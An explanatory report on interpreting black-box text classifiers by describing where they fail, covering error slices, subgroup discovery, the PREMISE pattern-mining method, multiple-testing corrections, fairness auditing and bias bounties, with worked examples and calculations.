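# Describing Where a Black-Box Classifier Fails as a Way to Interpret It

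## Two questions about a black-box classifier: why this answer, and where it fails

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. For example, a spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Most modern classifiers learn from examples and store what they learn as thousands or millions of numbers, which no person can read as reasons for an answer. A black-box classifier is one that people study only through its inputs and outputs.

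Without seeing inside a classifier, a person can take one input and look for what in it led to the answer. They can also run the classifier on many inputs, mark the wrong answers, and look for what the misclassified inputs have in common. These two activities need different data and developed in different research fields.

Finding errors requires held-out labelled data, meaning inputs the model did not see in training, each paired with its correct answer. Training examples are unsuitable because a model can memorize their labels. Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs on which the model's output matches the label, and each mismatch is an error.

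Accuracy is an average, so it can hide groups on which a classifier does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model is scored by log loss, which grows as it puts less probability on the right answer. Guessing, with equal probability on both answers, scores 0.69. The model's loss over all 30,000 people was 0.35, which looks acceptable. But it was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men, and 0.56 for the 400 or so people with doctorates, which is not far from guessing. A subset like these is called a slice, and the term usually refers to one on which the model does badly.

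Knowing which slice a classifier fails on helps people decide what to do about it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company testing an object detector for self-driving cars. If the company learns that the detector misses stop signs in snow, it can collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay the launch there. It could not identify either step from a lower accuracy figure alone.

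Searching for where a model fails means looking for systematic errors, which share a cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, gives the example of a term that a system misses every time because its dictionary lacks the word. Adding one dictionary entry fixes every instance. Other errors, such as those on novel misspellings or very rare contexts, are scattered, and no single fix removes them.

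### How a text becomes a row of yes-or-no features

The census model works on a table in which each person is a row and each feature, such as age, sex or education, is a column. People can describe where the model fails by naming a column and a value. A sentence has no columns, so people have to define features for it first.

The usual way is to list every distinct word in the data, called the vocabulary, and give each word a column. Each sentence is a row, with a "yes" in the columns of the words it contains and a "no" everywhere else. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, "How many ducks are in the picture?" has seven yeses and 9,993 noes. The row doesn't record word order, so "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" have identical rows.

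The classifier does not have to use these columns. Many text models turn words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related words near each other but that people cannot read. The yes-or-no columns let a person describe the model's behaviour in terms that a reader can check.

This representation is high-dimensional and discrete, and both properties cause trouble later on. High-dimensional means that it has very many columns. One collection of 16,000 sentences, discussed again below, contains 23,000 distinct items, mostly words. These form about 264 million possible pairs and some two trillion triples, which is far too many to look through by hand and enough for plenty of them to coincide with errors by chance. Discrete means that a sentence either contains an item such as "how" or doesn't, with nothing in between. An age can rise by a year, and a condition such as "over 30"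 covers many ages at once. No threshold can group "color" and "colour" in this way, because their columns are as unrelated as those for "color" and "rooster".

### Five questions about ducks and roosters

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer et al., 2022) uses a small invented example to show the difference between the two kinds of question. The task is visual question answering, in which a model must correctly answer a written question about a picture.

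| Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| How many ducks are in the picture? | wrong |
| What are the ducks eating? | wrong |
| How many roosters are in the puddle? | wrong |
| Do you see ducks in the puddle? | right |
| Are there many ducks playing? | right |

The model gets three of the five questions wrong, including both questions that contain "how" and "many". "Ducks" appears in four questions, but the model gets two of them right, so it does slightly better on those questions than it does overall. "Many" by itself is also a poor guide to its errors, since the model correctly answers "Are there many ducks playing?", which only calls for a yes or a no.

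So "questions that contain *how* and *many*" is a candidate for an error condition. An error condition is a statement about inputs that can be checked without running the model, and under which the model is wrong more often than usual. This one suggests that the model cannot count, but that is an interpretation, since the data contain only the two words and a record of wrong answers. Five questions are also too few to separate "how" with "many" from "how" alone, because both questions that contain "how" also contain "many". Telling them apart would require questions like "How does the woman look?" The condition also doesn't explain the error on "What are the ducks eating?", which may be an isolated error or the first sign of some other weakness.

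Suppose the model is asked "How many ducks are in the picture?" and answers "two" when there are five. To find out why, someone might delete the question's words one at a time, rerun the model after each deletion, and find that the answer changes only when "ducks" is removed. This would show that the answer depended on the word "ducks", but it wouldn't help predict errors, because "ducks" appears just as often in questions that the model gets right.

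The two inquiries also have different requirements. Someone who deletes words to explain an answer must be able to run the model on the altered questions, but does not need the correct answers, so the method works equally well when the prediction is right. Someone looking for error conditions needs correct answers to a large number of questions, but no longer needs the model once its answers to them have been recorded.

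### Local and global accounts

An explanation of a classifier can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a whole body of data. Most local explanations of text models are input-level, meaning they trace a prediction to parts of the input, such as its words.

This report uses LIME and Anchors as its examples of local methods. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), returns a short list of words from the text, each with a number for how strongly it counted for or against the predicted class. Anchors, introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), returns a rule based on a few words from the text. As long as those words stay in place, the prediction almost always stays the same, however the rest of the text changes. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that a text with "not" and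 "bad" in it gets the label "positive".

Like an error condition, that rule is a combination of words that a text either contains or doesn't. The anchor concerns which answer the model gives (here, a correct one), while the error condition "how" with "many" concerns whether the model's answer is correct, whatever that answer is.

Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, "not" correctly counts towards a positive label in a sentence containing "not bad", but it has no such effect in the next sentence. A reader who generalised from the first sentence would therefore be wrong about the second. Two years earlier, the same researchers had suggested showing the explanations for a handful of representative predictions together as a partial remedy. An error description is global because it covers a whole dataset, but it describes only the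 errors and does not explain how the model reaches its right answers.

Those right answers can also be a problem. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME then listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, among the words behind one of its predictions. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the model had picked up a shortcut, a surface feature it relies on that has no bearing on the task. Held-out posts from the same source carry the same headers, so the shortcut mostly produces correct answers on them. Someone who studied only the 6% of posts it got wrong could easily miss the shortcut. Conversely, even a careful explanation of one doctorate-holder's prediction would not reveal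 that the census model does badly on doctorate-holders in general.

### Where the two kinds of tool come from

The methods for finding error conditions go back to data mining in the 1990s, and at first had nothing to do with classifiers. Klösgen in 1996 and Wrobel in 1997 defined a task called subgroup discovery: given a population and a property of interest, find the groups in which the property is unusually common or rare. Wrobel, in *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups*, gives a medical example, that patients who once had treatment in a small hospital are significantly more likely to suffer complications. A group is interesting if it is both unusual and large, and Wrobel's score multiplies the two:

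quality = g × (p − p₀)

Here g is the share of the population in the group, p is the rate of the property inside the group, and p₀ is its rate overall. Groups below a minimum size score zero.

The formula also applies to the duck example if the "property" is a wrong answer. The overall error rate p₀ is 0.6. "How" with "many" covers 0.4 of the questions with an error rate of 1, so it scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. "Ducks" covers 0.8 of the questions with an error rate of 0.5, so it scores 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.08. "Roosters" also has an error rate of 1, but it covers only one question, so it scores 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08.

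At about the same time, Dong and Li (1999), in *Efficient Mining of Emerging Patterns*, compared two datasets by looking for emerging patterns, which are combinations of items that are significantly more frequent in one dataset than in the other. If one dataset holds the questions a model got wrong and the other those it got right, "how" with "many" is an emerging pattern because it appears in two thirds of the questions the model got wrong and in none of the others. Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009) later argued that subgroup discovery, emerging patterns and contrast sets were variants of one task, whose aim is to describe rather than predict. Their paper, *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to know the circumstances in which machines break down in order to avoid them, not to forecast the next breakdown.

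In *Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work*, Duivesteijn and Thaele (2014) applied this method to a classifier's mistakes. They studied data from a telescope on La Palma that records flashes of light from particles hitting the atmosphere. The classifier has to distinguish the rare flashes caused by gamma rays from those caused by protons, which are a thousand to ten thousand times more common. Nobody can check the answers for real flashes, so the researchers used simulated ones, where the cause is known, and searched for conditions on the measurements under which the classifier did worst. They also tried the method on a standard dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, where the top condition was "no odour". That made sense to them because earlier published rules for the same data classed odourless mushrooms as edible in one case and poisonous in another.

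Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder similarly searches combinations of feature values for large, simply described slices where the model performs significantly worse than on the rest of the data. Later work on tables includes *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which extends the telescope method from two classes to many and to models that predict a number. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents a search for groups in which two models diverge, which can show where a simpler model is unreliable.

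Local explanation has a shorter history. Methods that explained single predictions existed by 2010, but LIME is the usual starting point for text because it works with any classifier and gives its answer in words. Its inventors argued in the Anchors paper for staying local, because text and images have so many features that hardly any readable system of global rules suits them.

In 2022, Hedderich and colleagues brought the two lines of work together for text. Their method, PREMISE, looks for a small set of word combinations that together account for which inputs a model gets wrong, and they tested it against tools from both traditions. They note that Slice Finder and the telescope method had only been tried on data with fewer than 50 features. In their own tests, Slice Finder did not finish a single run within twelve hours. They ran Anchors on a model that finds names of people, places and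 organisations in text, using the collection with 23,000 distinct items. Anchors took several days to work through the model's errors and produced about 4,100 rules, many of them long and specific to one sentence. PREMISE took a few hours and returned 190 patterns.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which was not designed to summarise errors. Still, it shows that the pessimism about global rules for text does not extend to rules about errors alone. It may well be hopeless to describe everything a text model does in a few hundred readable rules, but describing a good part of where it goes wrong is a smaller job. The approach has since moved beyond classifiers. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) use word patterns, with PREMISE among the methods for finding them, to compare the texts that a language model writes under two different prompts. In one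 case, they found that changing a doctor's last name in the prompt drastically shifted the balance of genders in the stories the model wrote.

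## What counts as a description of errors

An error condition must be checkable without running the model. This rules out "the model answers with a number", because nobody can check it until the model has answered. The model must also be wrong more often when the condition holds than it is overall.

Two numbers measure how much a condition matters. The performance gap is the model's accuracy on all the data minus its accuracy on the inputs that meet the condition. Error coverage is the share of the model's errors that occur on those inputs.

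Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%. A certain word occurs in 50 of the questions, and the model gets 40 of those wrong, an error rate of 80%. Its accuracy on those 50 questions is 20%, compared with 80% overall, a gap of 60 points. The error coverage is the share of all errors that occur in questions with the word, which is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

A user with a new question containing the word can use the gap to judge how far to trust the answer, and a developer can use the coverage to see how many errors would go away if they fixed this weakness. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a word that appears in only one question, which the model gets wrong, has a gap of 80 points and an error coverage of 0.5%.

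Wrobel's score for this word is 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.03. At the usual error rate of 0.2, the 50 questions containing the word would include 10 errors. They actually include 40, and the score is the 30 extra errors divided by the total of 1,000 questions.

Researchers use different baselines. Chung and colleagues compare a slice with everything outside it, which here means an error rate of 80% against about 17% (160 errors in 950 questions). They divide the difference by the typical spread of the losses to get an effect size. For this word it is about 1.6, and 1.3 is very large by the rule of thumb they cite. Johnson and colleagues compare images only with other images of the same true class, and count a description as correct only if the gap exceeds a threshold, such as 20 points.

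Some threshold is necessary, because a description can meet the requirement "wrong more often than overall" and still be too broad to show where the model fails. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 questions have more than three words, and the model gets 198 of these wrong. "The question has more than three words" then meets the definition, with an error rate of 20.8% and an error coverage of 99%, even though it applies to 95% of the questions.

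### What a good set of conditions needs

An error description is a set of error conditions that together are meant to account for a model's systematic errors. A good description holds on new data and uses few conditions, which overlap little and which the reader can check.

These aims conflict. Someone could write 200 conditions, each quoting one of the 200 misanswered questions in full. These would cover every error without overlap, and anyone could check them, but they wouldn't help predict whether the model will get a new question wrong. Merging them into a few broad conditions makes the list readable, but the broader conditions also cover many questions that the model gets right.

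Chung and colleagues describe the same tension for tabular data. "Country = Germany" may be so broad that the model does little worse on it than elsewhere. "Country = Germany, gender = male, age = 30" may have a high loss, but it covers so few people that fixing it would hardly help. Slice Finder ranks slices by fewest clauses, then largest size, then largest effect. It drops a slice if a shorter version also passes the tests. This favours readers who want a short list over those who want the most exact one.

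Overlap makes a list look more complete than it is. If two words each cover 40 errors but share 30 of them, together they cover 50 errors, not 80. Overlap also arises easily, because adding an irrelevant word to a real pattern usually gives another pattern that looks real. In *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) give the example of prostate cancer, which is associated with being male. Men with prostate cancer whose names contain a "G" are also more common than they would be if sex and the illness were unrelated, although the letter is irrelevant. When Hedderich and colleagues ran a subgroup discovery program on visual question answering, it often returned ten or more patterns for the same cause of error.

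Removing overlap makes a list shorter, but it may lead the reader to blame the wrong word. If two words nearly always appear together, the data can't show which of them goes with the errors, and the shorter list keeps only one.

### Conditions that look real by chance

A vocabulary of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs. If none of them were related to the model's errors, testing each pair at the 1% level would still let through about one in a hundred by chance, or about 5,000 pairs.

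The real number would be lower, because most pairs of words are too rare to pass. If a pair appears in just two of the 1,000 questions and the model gets both wrong, the probability of this happening by chance is about 4%, which fails the test. If it appears in three and the model gets all three wrong, the probability is 0.8%, which passes, so three questions are enough to produce a false finding. Even a short search carries this risk. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at the 5% level give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

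The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 499,500 pairs, 1% becomes roughly one in 50 million. The word from the worked example would pass easily, since the chance of getting 40 errors in 50 questions by luck is below one in a billion billion. But the correction can miss weaknesses tied to rare conditions. Even if the model got every question containing a pair wrong, the pair would have to appear in at least eleven questions to pass, so a real weakness that appeared in only ten would be missed.

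Bonferroni limits the probability of even one false finding. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend it where a false finding is intolerable, as in approving a medical treatment. For exploratory work, they note that people often prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the second smallest with twice that threshold, and the hundredth with a hundred times that threshold. It then accepts every result up to the last one that meets its own threshold. Many strong findings therefore make it easier for weaker ones to pass.

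Another remedy is to use some of the data to propose conditions and the rest to test them. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) notes that correcting for every possible pattern would leave none significant, and describes splitting the data in half as an alternative. If the first 500 questions suggest 100 pairs, only those 100 need testing on the other 500 questions. The Bonferroni threshold is then one in 10,000 instead of one in 50 million. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the gap. The pairs that looked worst in the first half did so partly through bad luck, so their gaps tend to shrink in the second. However, each step has only half the data.

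Johnson and colleagues also test descriptions on new examples. They find up to 40 new images that match a person's description of a slice and measure the model's accuracy on them, because a slice can mislead even when its images look alike. Hedderich and colleagues rely less on statistical tests. Their method, PREMISE, uses an uncorrected 1% test only to discard weak candidates, then chooses patterns by how well they compress the data.

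Fairness research has developed the most careful versions of these checks, because wrongly reporting a disparity and wrongly ruling one out both do harm. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) examined COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. They used records of 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups in which people who did not reoffend were rated "high-risk" at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and kept the expected share of false flags at 10%. The method needs only the recorded predictions and outcomes.

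Cherian and Candès also show how to certify that a model does well enough on a group. They resample the data at random many times and record the largest deviation in any group each time, giving small groups less weight. From these deviations they get limits that hold for all the groups at once. They apply the stricter standard here because they consider a false certificate of fairness worse than a false flag.

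*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops another test that limits the share of false flags. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a group's disparity exceeds a set tolerance rather than zero. This matters for large datasets, where even a gap of half a point can be statistically significant. Its simulations also show how quickly dividing the data shrinks each group, since 1,000 observations split among 26 groups leave fewer than 40 in each.

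### Faulty labels and conditions that use the answer

Statistical tests can establish that a model disagrees with the labels more often under some condition, but not that the model is at fault. Hedderich and colleagues found that a model for recognising names did badly on sentences containing "God", "Jesus" or "Samuel". The dataset, OntoNotes, includes Bible excerpts that nobody had labelled, so the model was counted as wrong whenever it correctly marked a name there.

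"The sentence contains *Samuel*" is still an error condition by the definition, and it was useful because it led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Replicating the result on held-out sentences would not have exposed the flaw, because those sentences come from the same collection and lack the same labels, so someone has to read a few of the sentences to find it.

Faulty labels can hide failures as well. One of the visual question answering models that Hedderich and colleagues studied had a limited vocabulary, and the recorded correct answer to questions containing "clock" and "time" was usually a placeholder for an unknown word. The model was marked correct when it gave the placeholder, even though this did not answer the question.

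A different problem is that a condition mentioning the true answer can't warn someone who doesn't know that answer yet. Hedderich and colleagues added the correct answer to each question and searched again. Among questions asking when a picture was taken, the model tended to be right if the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime", and wrong if it was "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime". This makes sense, since it is easier to tell day from night in a photograph than morning from afternoon.

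A condition that depends on the true answer isn't strictly an error condition, because the true answer is not part of the input. "Stop signs in snow" is an example, since a person can apply it only if they already know that the photograph contains a stop sign. Such conditions can still help a developer who has the labels and wants to know what training examples to collect. They can also be trivial. If a spam filter labels everything "not spam", saying that it is wrong on every spam email only restates what it does.

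The extreme case is the group of all inputs the model gets wrong. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that any imperfect classifier could be accused of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They avoid this by considering only groups from a family of limited complexity, such as those defined by combinations of attributes.

### Why a high error rate does not show that the model could do better

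Some inputs are impossible for any model to classify reliably. For example, no classifier can reliably identify a person from a photograph too blurry to show their face. The description "the image is blurry" may have a large gap, hold up on new data and be easy to check, but still reveal no defect in the model.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes events in which outsiders earn rewards for finding groups on which a model does badly, much as security researchers look for bugs in software. Each participant must submit a group together with another model that does better on it. If a high error rate were enough, people could collect rewards for submitting groups such as blurry images, on which any model might do badly.

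The pair is a certificate of sub-optimality if it meets two requirements:

share of the data in the group ≥ μ

error of the old model on the group − error of the new model on the group ≥ Δ

Here μ and Δ are positive numbers. Suppose someone trains a small model on questions containing the word from the worked example, and it gets 15 of the 50 wrong, where the old model got 40 wrong. The group's share is 0.05 and the improvement is 0.5. It doesn't matter if the new model is useless on other questions, because the organisers will use it only for this group and keep the old model for the rest. Total errors fall from 200 to 175, so the overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

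Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a certificate exists exactly when some other model could do better with the same inputs. They also show that the process must end. If every accepted pair lowers the overall error rate by at least one percentage point, a model that starts at 20% error can accept at most 20 pairs. A new pair could make an earlier group worse where the two overlap, so the procedure returns to an earlier version of the model for that group if that version did better.

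Bounties make the problem of chance findings worse, because people can adjust each submission in response to the last result. The organisers therefore reveal only whether they accepted a pair. Under this rule, going from a thousand submissions to a million takes less than twice as much held-out data, but halving the smallest improvement that the procedure must detect takes eight times as much.

The researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students, who improved models that make yes-or-no predictions from US census records. These are three of the groups that one of the best teams submitted, in the order of submission:

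| Group | Overall error before | Group error before | Group error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 28.0% | 28.7% | 17.3% |
| People over 30 working without pay in a family business | 17.0% | 22.6% | 14.5% |
| Real estate brokers and sales agents | 16.8% | 31.5% | 29.1% |

The gap for men was less than one point, so a search for error conditions would have missed them. But the error rate for men could fall by 11 points, because the first model performed poorly for everyone. The gap for real estate brokers was almost 15 points, but the students' new model removed only about 2.5 of those points. So the size of a gap is a poor predictor of how much a model could improve. The trial left out the safeguards against overfitting, so some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance, but the improvement for men is too large to be explained that way.

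If many people try and fail to find a better model, Globus-Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that the group needs better data, though it does not prove that no better model exists. "Best possible" also depends on what the data records. No model can identify the face in a blurry photograph, but one might if the picture were taken with a better camera.

In a larger trial, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (*Diversified Ensembling*, 2024) had 45 student teams try to improve a shared model that predicts income. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, almost half of them from one team that had automated its search. Only 20 were added to the shared model. The model was fairly good to begin with, and certificates become harder to find as a model improves.

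Whether a description needs a certificate depends on its purpose. A high error rate on blurry photographs is enough to justify a warning, because users should be wary of those answers whether or not a better model exists. Claiming that the developers should have done better also requires the better model.

### How hard it is to check every group

Checking groups one attribute at a time can miss serious failures. Kearns and colleagues imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. It looks fair on each attribute, but it rejects every black woman. A text model could similarly fail on a combination of words while doing no worse than usual on each word alone.

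So one has to check combinations, and 1,000 words have 2 to the power of 1,000 possible combinations, a number with 302 digits. Kearns and colleagues show that the main obstacle is the computing time needed to find the worst group. The amount of data is a smaller obstacle because the data needed grows roughly in line with the number of attributes, not the number of combinations.

They prove that this search is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a family of simple rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels clearly better than a coin flip, the program must find one that also beats the coin flip, though perhaps by a smaller margin. It cannot assume that any rule fits perfectly.

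Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people, and we treat its decisions as the labels to predict. If it accepts 70% of some large group, then guessing "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else beats a coin flip. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than a coin flip, then the people it labels "accepted" or those it labels "rejected" have an unusual acceptance rate. A method for finding groups with unusual acceptance rates can therefore be used to predict the decisions, and vice versa, with some loss of precision.

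Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even when the rules are simple combinations like "black and female". Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are datasets on which no method can find the unfair groups in reasonable time. Kearns and colleagues prove this for acceptance rates and false positive rates, not for overall error. But their argument uses only a yes-or-no mark on each input, so it should also apply when the mark is "wrong" instead of "accepted".

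A search that finds no error condition does not show that none exists. When a search does find one, anyone can verify it by counting. The risk of missing a condition matters less for short conditions, because a computer can check, for example, all of the roughly 166 million three-word combinations from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

Searches can still work on ordinary data despite this result. People routinely train useful classifiers of kinds that are hard to learn in the worst case, and by the equivalence, the same tools can search for groups. Kearns and colleagues searched for groups with simple regression methods on crime data with 18 protected attributes, and found the approach effective.

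*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that even deciding whether a harmed group exists, without naming it, is hard in the worst case. The search becomes feasible if the data follows certain well-behaved distributions, and an auditor can test whether it does. If the data passes and the search finds no seriously harmed group, the auditor can guarantee that the classifier is fair to every group in the family.

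## Finding word patterns that mark errors

A computer can count a model's errors for every combination of two or three words, but this produces thousands of overlapping combinations, too many to read through. PREMISE, a method by Hedderich and colleagues, reduces them to a short list by keeping those that help most to compress the data.

### Choosing patterns by the length of a message

*The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2020) uses a text that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times to illustrate that regular data have short descriptions. A one-line program can print this text. If the same letters came in random order, any program that printed them would have to contain the whole text.

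No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given dataset. The minimum description length principle avoids this problem by allowing only one kind of description and choosing the one with the smallest total length:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

In PREMISE, M is a set of patterns. L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the patterns, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to write out the data using them. Each new pattern increases L(M), so it belongs in the set only if it reduces L(D | M) by more.

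Galbrun explains that only the lengths of the compressed data matter, because they allow sets of patterns to be compared. Nobody sends or stores the compressed data, but the description must still be complete, since otherwise a set of patterns could look good just because it left something out.

### The code length of one word

Suppose a sender has 1,000 questions and wants to tell a receiver which of them contain a certain word. The receiver already knows which 200 questions the model got wrong. As in the earlier example, the word occurs in 50 questions, and the model got 40 of those wrong.

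The sender could ignore the errors and simply say which 50 of the 1,000 questions contain the word. The number of ways to choose 50 things from 1,000 is the binomial coefficient C(1000, 50), which is about 10 to the power of 85. If both sides have a numbered list of all these ways, the sender needs only to give one number from the list, which takes

log₂ C(1000, 50) ≈ 282.3 bits

Alternatively, the sender could deal with the wrong and right answers separately, saying which 40 of the 200 wrong answers and which 10 of the 800 right answers involve the word:

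log₂ C(200, 40) + log₂ C(800, 10) ≈ 140.6 + 74.6 ≈ 215 bits

This saves about 67 bits because the word is concentrated in the smaller group. The table shows how the saving changes if the word still occurs in 50 questions but the model gets a different number of them wrong.

| Wrong answers with the word | Right answers with the word | Bits when sent separately | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 215.1 | 67.2 |
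| 28 | 22 | 255.1 | 27.2 |
| 18 | 32 | 274.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 279.5 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 265.7 | 16.6 |

In the fourth row, the error rate is 20% both for the word's questions and for all questions, so the word is unrelated to the errors. Sending it separately still saves about 3 bits because the calculation assumes that the receiver already knows the 10/40 split, which a complete message would have to include.

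The description would also have to name the word. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and adding a one-word pattern to the model takes about 26 bits in total. The word in the first row saves well over 26 bits, but the word in the fourth row saves fewer bits than it takes to name it. If a word occurs 50 times, about 28 of those occurrences must coincide with errors, nearly three times the expected number, before adding the word to PREMISE's model saves bits overall.

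We can also read the savings as probabilities. If someone shuffled the "right" and "wrong" marks at random among the questions, the chance of getting exactly the 40/10 split would be 2⁻⁶⁷, or less than one in a hundred billion billion. The chance of getting exactly the 10/40 split would be about one in seven.

Of the five questions about ducks and roosters, "how" occurs in two of the three that the classifier got wrong and in neither of the two it got right. Encoding "how" separately for the two groups saves 1.7 bits, but naming one of the 16 words in those questions takes 4 bits. PREMISE would therefore report nothing, which is reasonable with so little data.

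The code lengths depend on the designers' choices. Galbrun notes that designers of such codes can give some kinds of pattern longer codes than others, which invites the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale". A different but equally legitimate code might require 25 errors instead of 28. This hardly matters for the word in the first row, but it could determine whether a borderline pattern is listed.

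### Combinations and alternatives

PREMISE can join words in two ways. "And" requires all the words to be present, as in "how" and "many". "Exactly one of" requires one word from a group, so it can cover synonyms and variant spellings. The two can be nested. For example, one pattern the researchers found consists of "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". This partly solves the problem that "color" and "colour" have unrelated columns in the table of words.

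When a pattern joins words with "and", a receiver who knows which questions match the pattern also knows that they contain all its words. The sender has to add only the words' other occurrences. With "exactly one of", the sender also has to specify which word each matching question contains, so grouping words is worthwhile only if they behave alike.

Longer patterns take more bits to name. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, naming a pair takes about 19 bits and naming three words about 27. Much as with the Bonferroni correction, a pattern from a larger pool of candidates needs stronger evidence.

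The code also discourages redundant patterns. Suppose the set already contains "how" with "many", and the program considers adding "how" with "many" and "people". Naming the new pattern would take at least 27 bits, but the receiver already knows where "how" and "many" occur in those questions. Adding it shortens the total message only if the model's error rate on questions about people differs enough from its error rate on other counting questions.

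### How PREMISE searches

There are too many possible sets of patterns to try them all. Ten words can form 1,023 combinations with "and" alone, and the number of possible sets of those combinations has 308 digits. PREMISE therefore uses a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time and never examines most of the alternatives.

The search starts from a description in which each word is sent on its own, without regard to errors. It then builds candidates from the words and patterns it already has, calculates how much each would shorten the total description, and adds the one that would shorten it most. It repeats this until no candidate makes the description shorter. This kind of search can miss a three-word pattern if none of its parts stands out, and it may not find the best set of patterns.

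A candidate pattern must pass Fisher's exact test at the 1% level before it can be added. The test calculates how likely the pattern would be to split at least as unevenly between right and wrong answers if the right and wrong marks were shuffled at random. The filter is needed because some words compress well for reasons unrelated to errors. "Fire" and "hydrant" usually appear together, so sending them as a pair saves bits even if the model answers questions about fire hydrants well. The test removes such pairs because they are no more common among wrong answers than among right ones.

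The test is much easier to pass than the compression requirement. In the table above, a word with 18 errors in 50 questions would pass the test, but it would save only 8 bits, too few to enter the set.

"Exactly one of" needs a different filter. Most pairs of words never occur in the same question, so almost any two words, such as "rooster" and "violin", satisfy "exactly one of" wherever either appears. To avoid meaningless groups, PREMISE selects candidate words with similar word embeddings. These embeddings do not come from the classifier under study, so it can remain a black box.

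Words with similar embeddings tend to be used in similar ways, but they may not mean the same thing. For example, one group PREMISE found contains "say", "like", "think", "know" and "want", which aren't synonyms but all fit into questions such as "What does the sign say?" and "What does the man want?"

### Why earlier tools struggle with large vocabularies

The older tools were mostly designed for other purposes, and they fail on text in different ways. Slice Finder usually fails because there are too many combinations to check. Chung and colleagues designed it to start with conditions on a single feature and add one feature at a time, extending every slice not already found to be problematic. With a large vocabulary, it has to extend nearly every word. The 15 features of the census data form only 105 pairs, while 23,000 items form hundreds of millions.

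Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the number of slices can grow exponentially. They suggest spreading the work over several computers or searching a sample of the data, though a sample can miss small slices. Their system can also build a decision tree, which splits the data by one feature at a time. This is faster, but the tree's slices can't overlap, so it finds at most one of two overlapping problems.

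*AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a later search that examines the most promising slices first and stops extending a slice once it contains too few examples. This should save a lot of work on text, where most words are rare, but it also means the search can't find a weakness tied to a rare word.

Cortana, a program for subgroup discovery, judges each group separately, so it lists many overlapping patterns. The telescope study by Duivesteijn and Thaele also uses subgroup discovery. It ranks the flashes by the classifier's probabilities and measures how well the ranking separates gamma rays from protons, whereas PREMISE needs only a label marking each answer right or wrong.

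Rule lists, which are chains of "if … then" rules, tend to return too few word patterns because they aim to predict whether an answer is right. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of all questions and on 40% of those containing a certain word. The best guess is still "right" when the word is present, so including the word doesn't make the predictions more accurate, even though questions containing it have twice the overall error rate.

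Significant-pattern mining has the opposite problem. It returns every word combination whose frequency differs significantly between two groups, including many that differ from each other only by an irrelevant word.

Walter, Fischer and Vreeken (2023), in *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search*, compared several of these tools with PREMISE and with their own method, DiffNaps. They used medical data instead of text, but the numbers of patterns had the same extremes. The first dataset has 5,000 records of symptoms from 41 diseases, with 131 features. The second has 222 samples of cancerous or healthy breast tissue, with about 20,000 features.

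| Tool | Patterns for diseases | Patterns for breast tissue |
|---|---|---|
| CART (decision tree) | 1 | 1 |
| CLASSY (rule list) | 25 | 3 |
| SPuManTE (significant patterns) | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| PREMISE | 187 | did not finish |
| DiffNaps | 838 | 146 |

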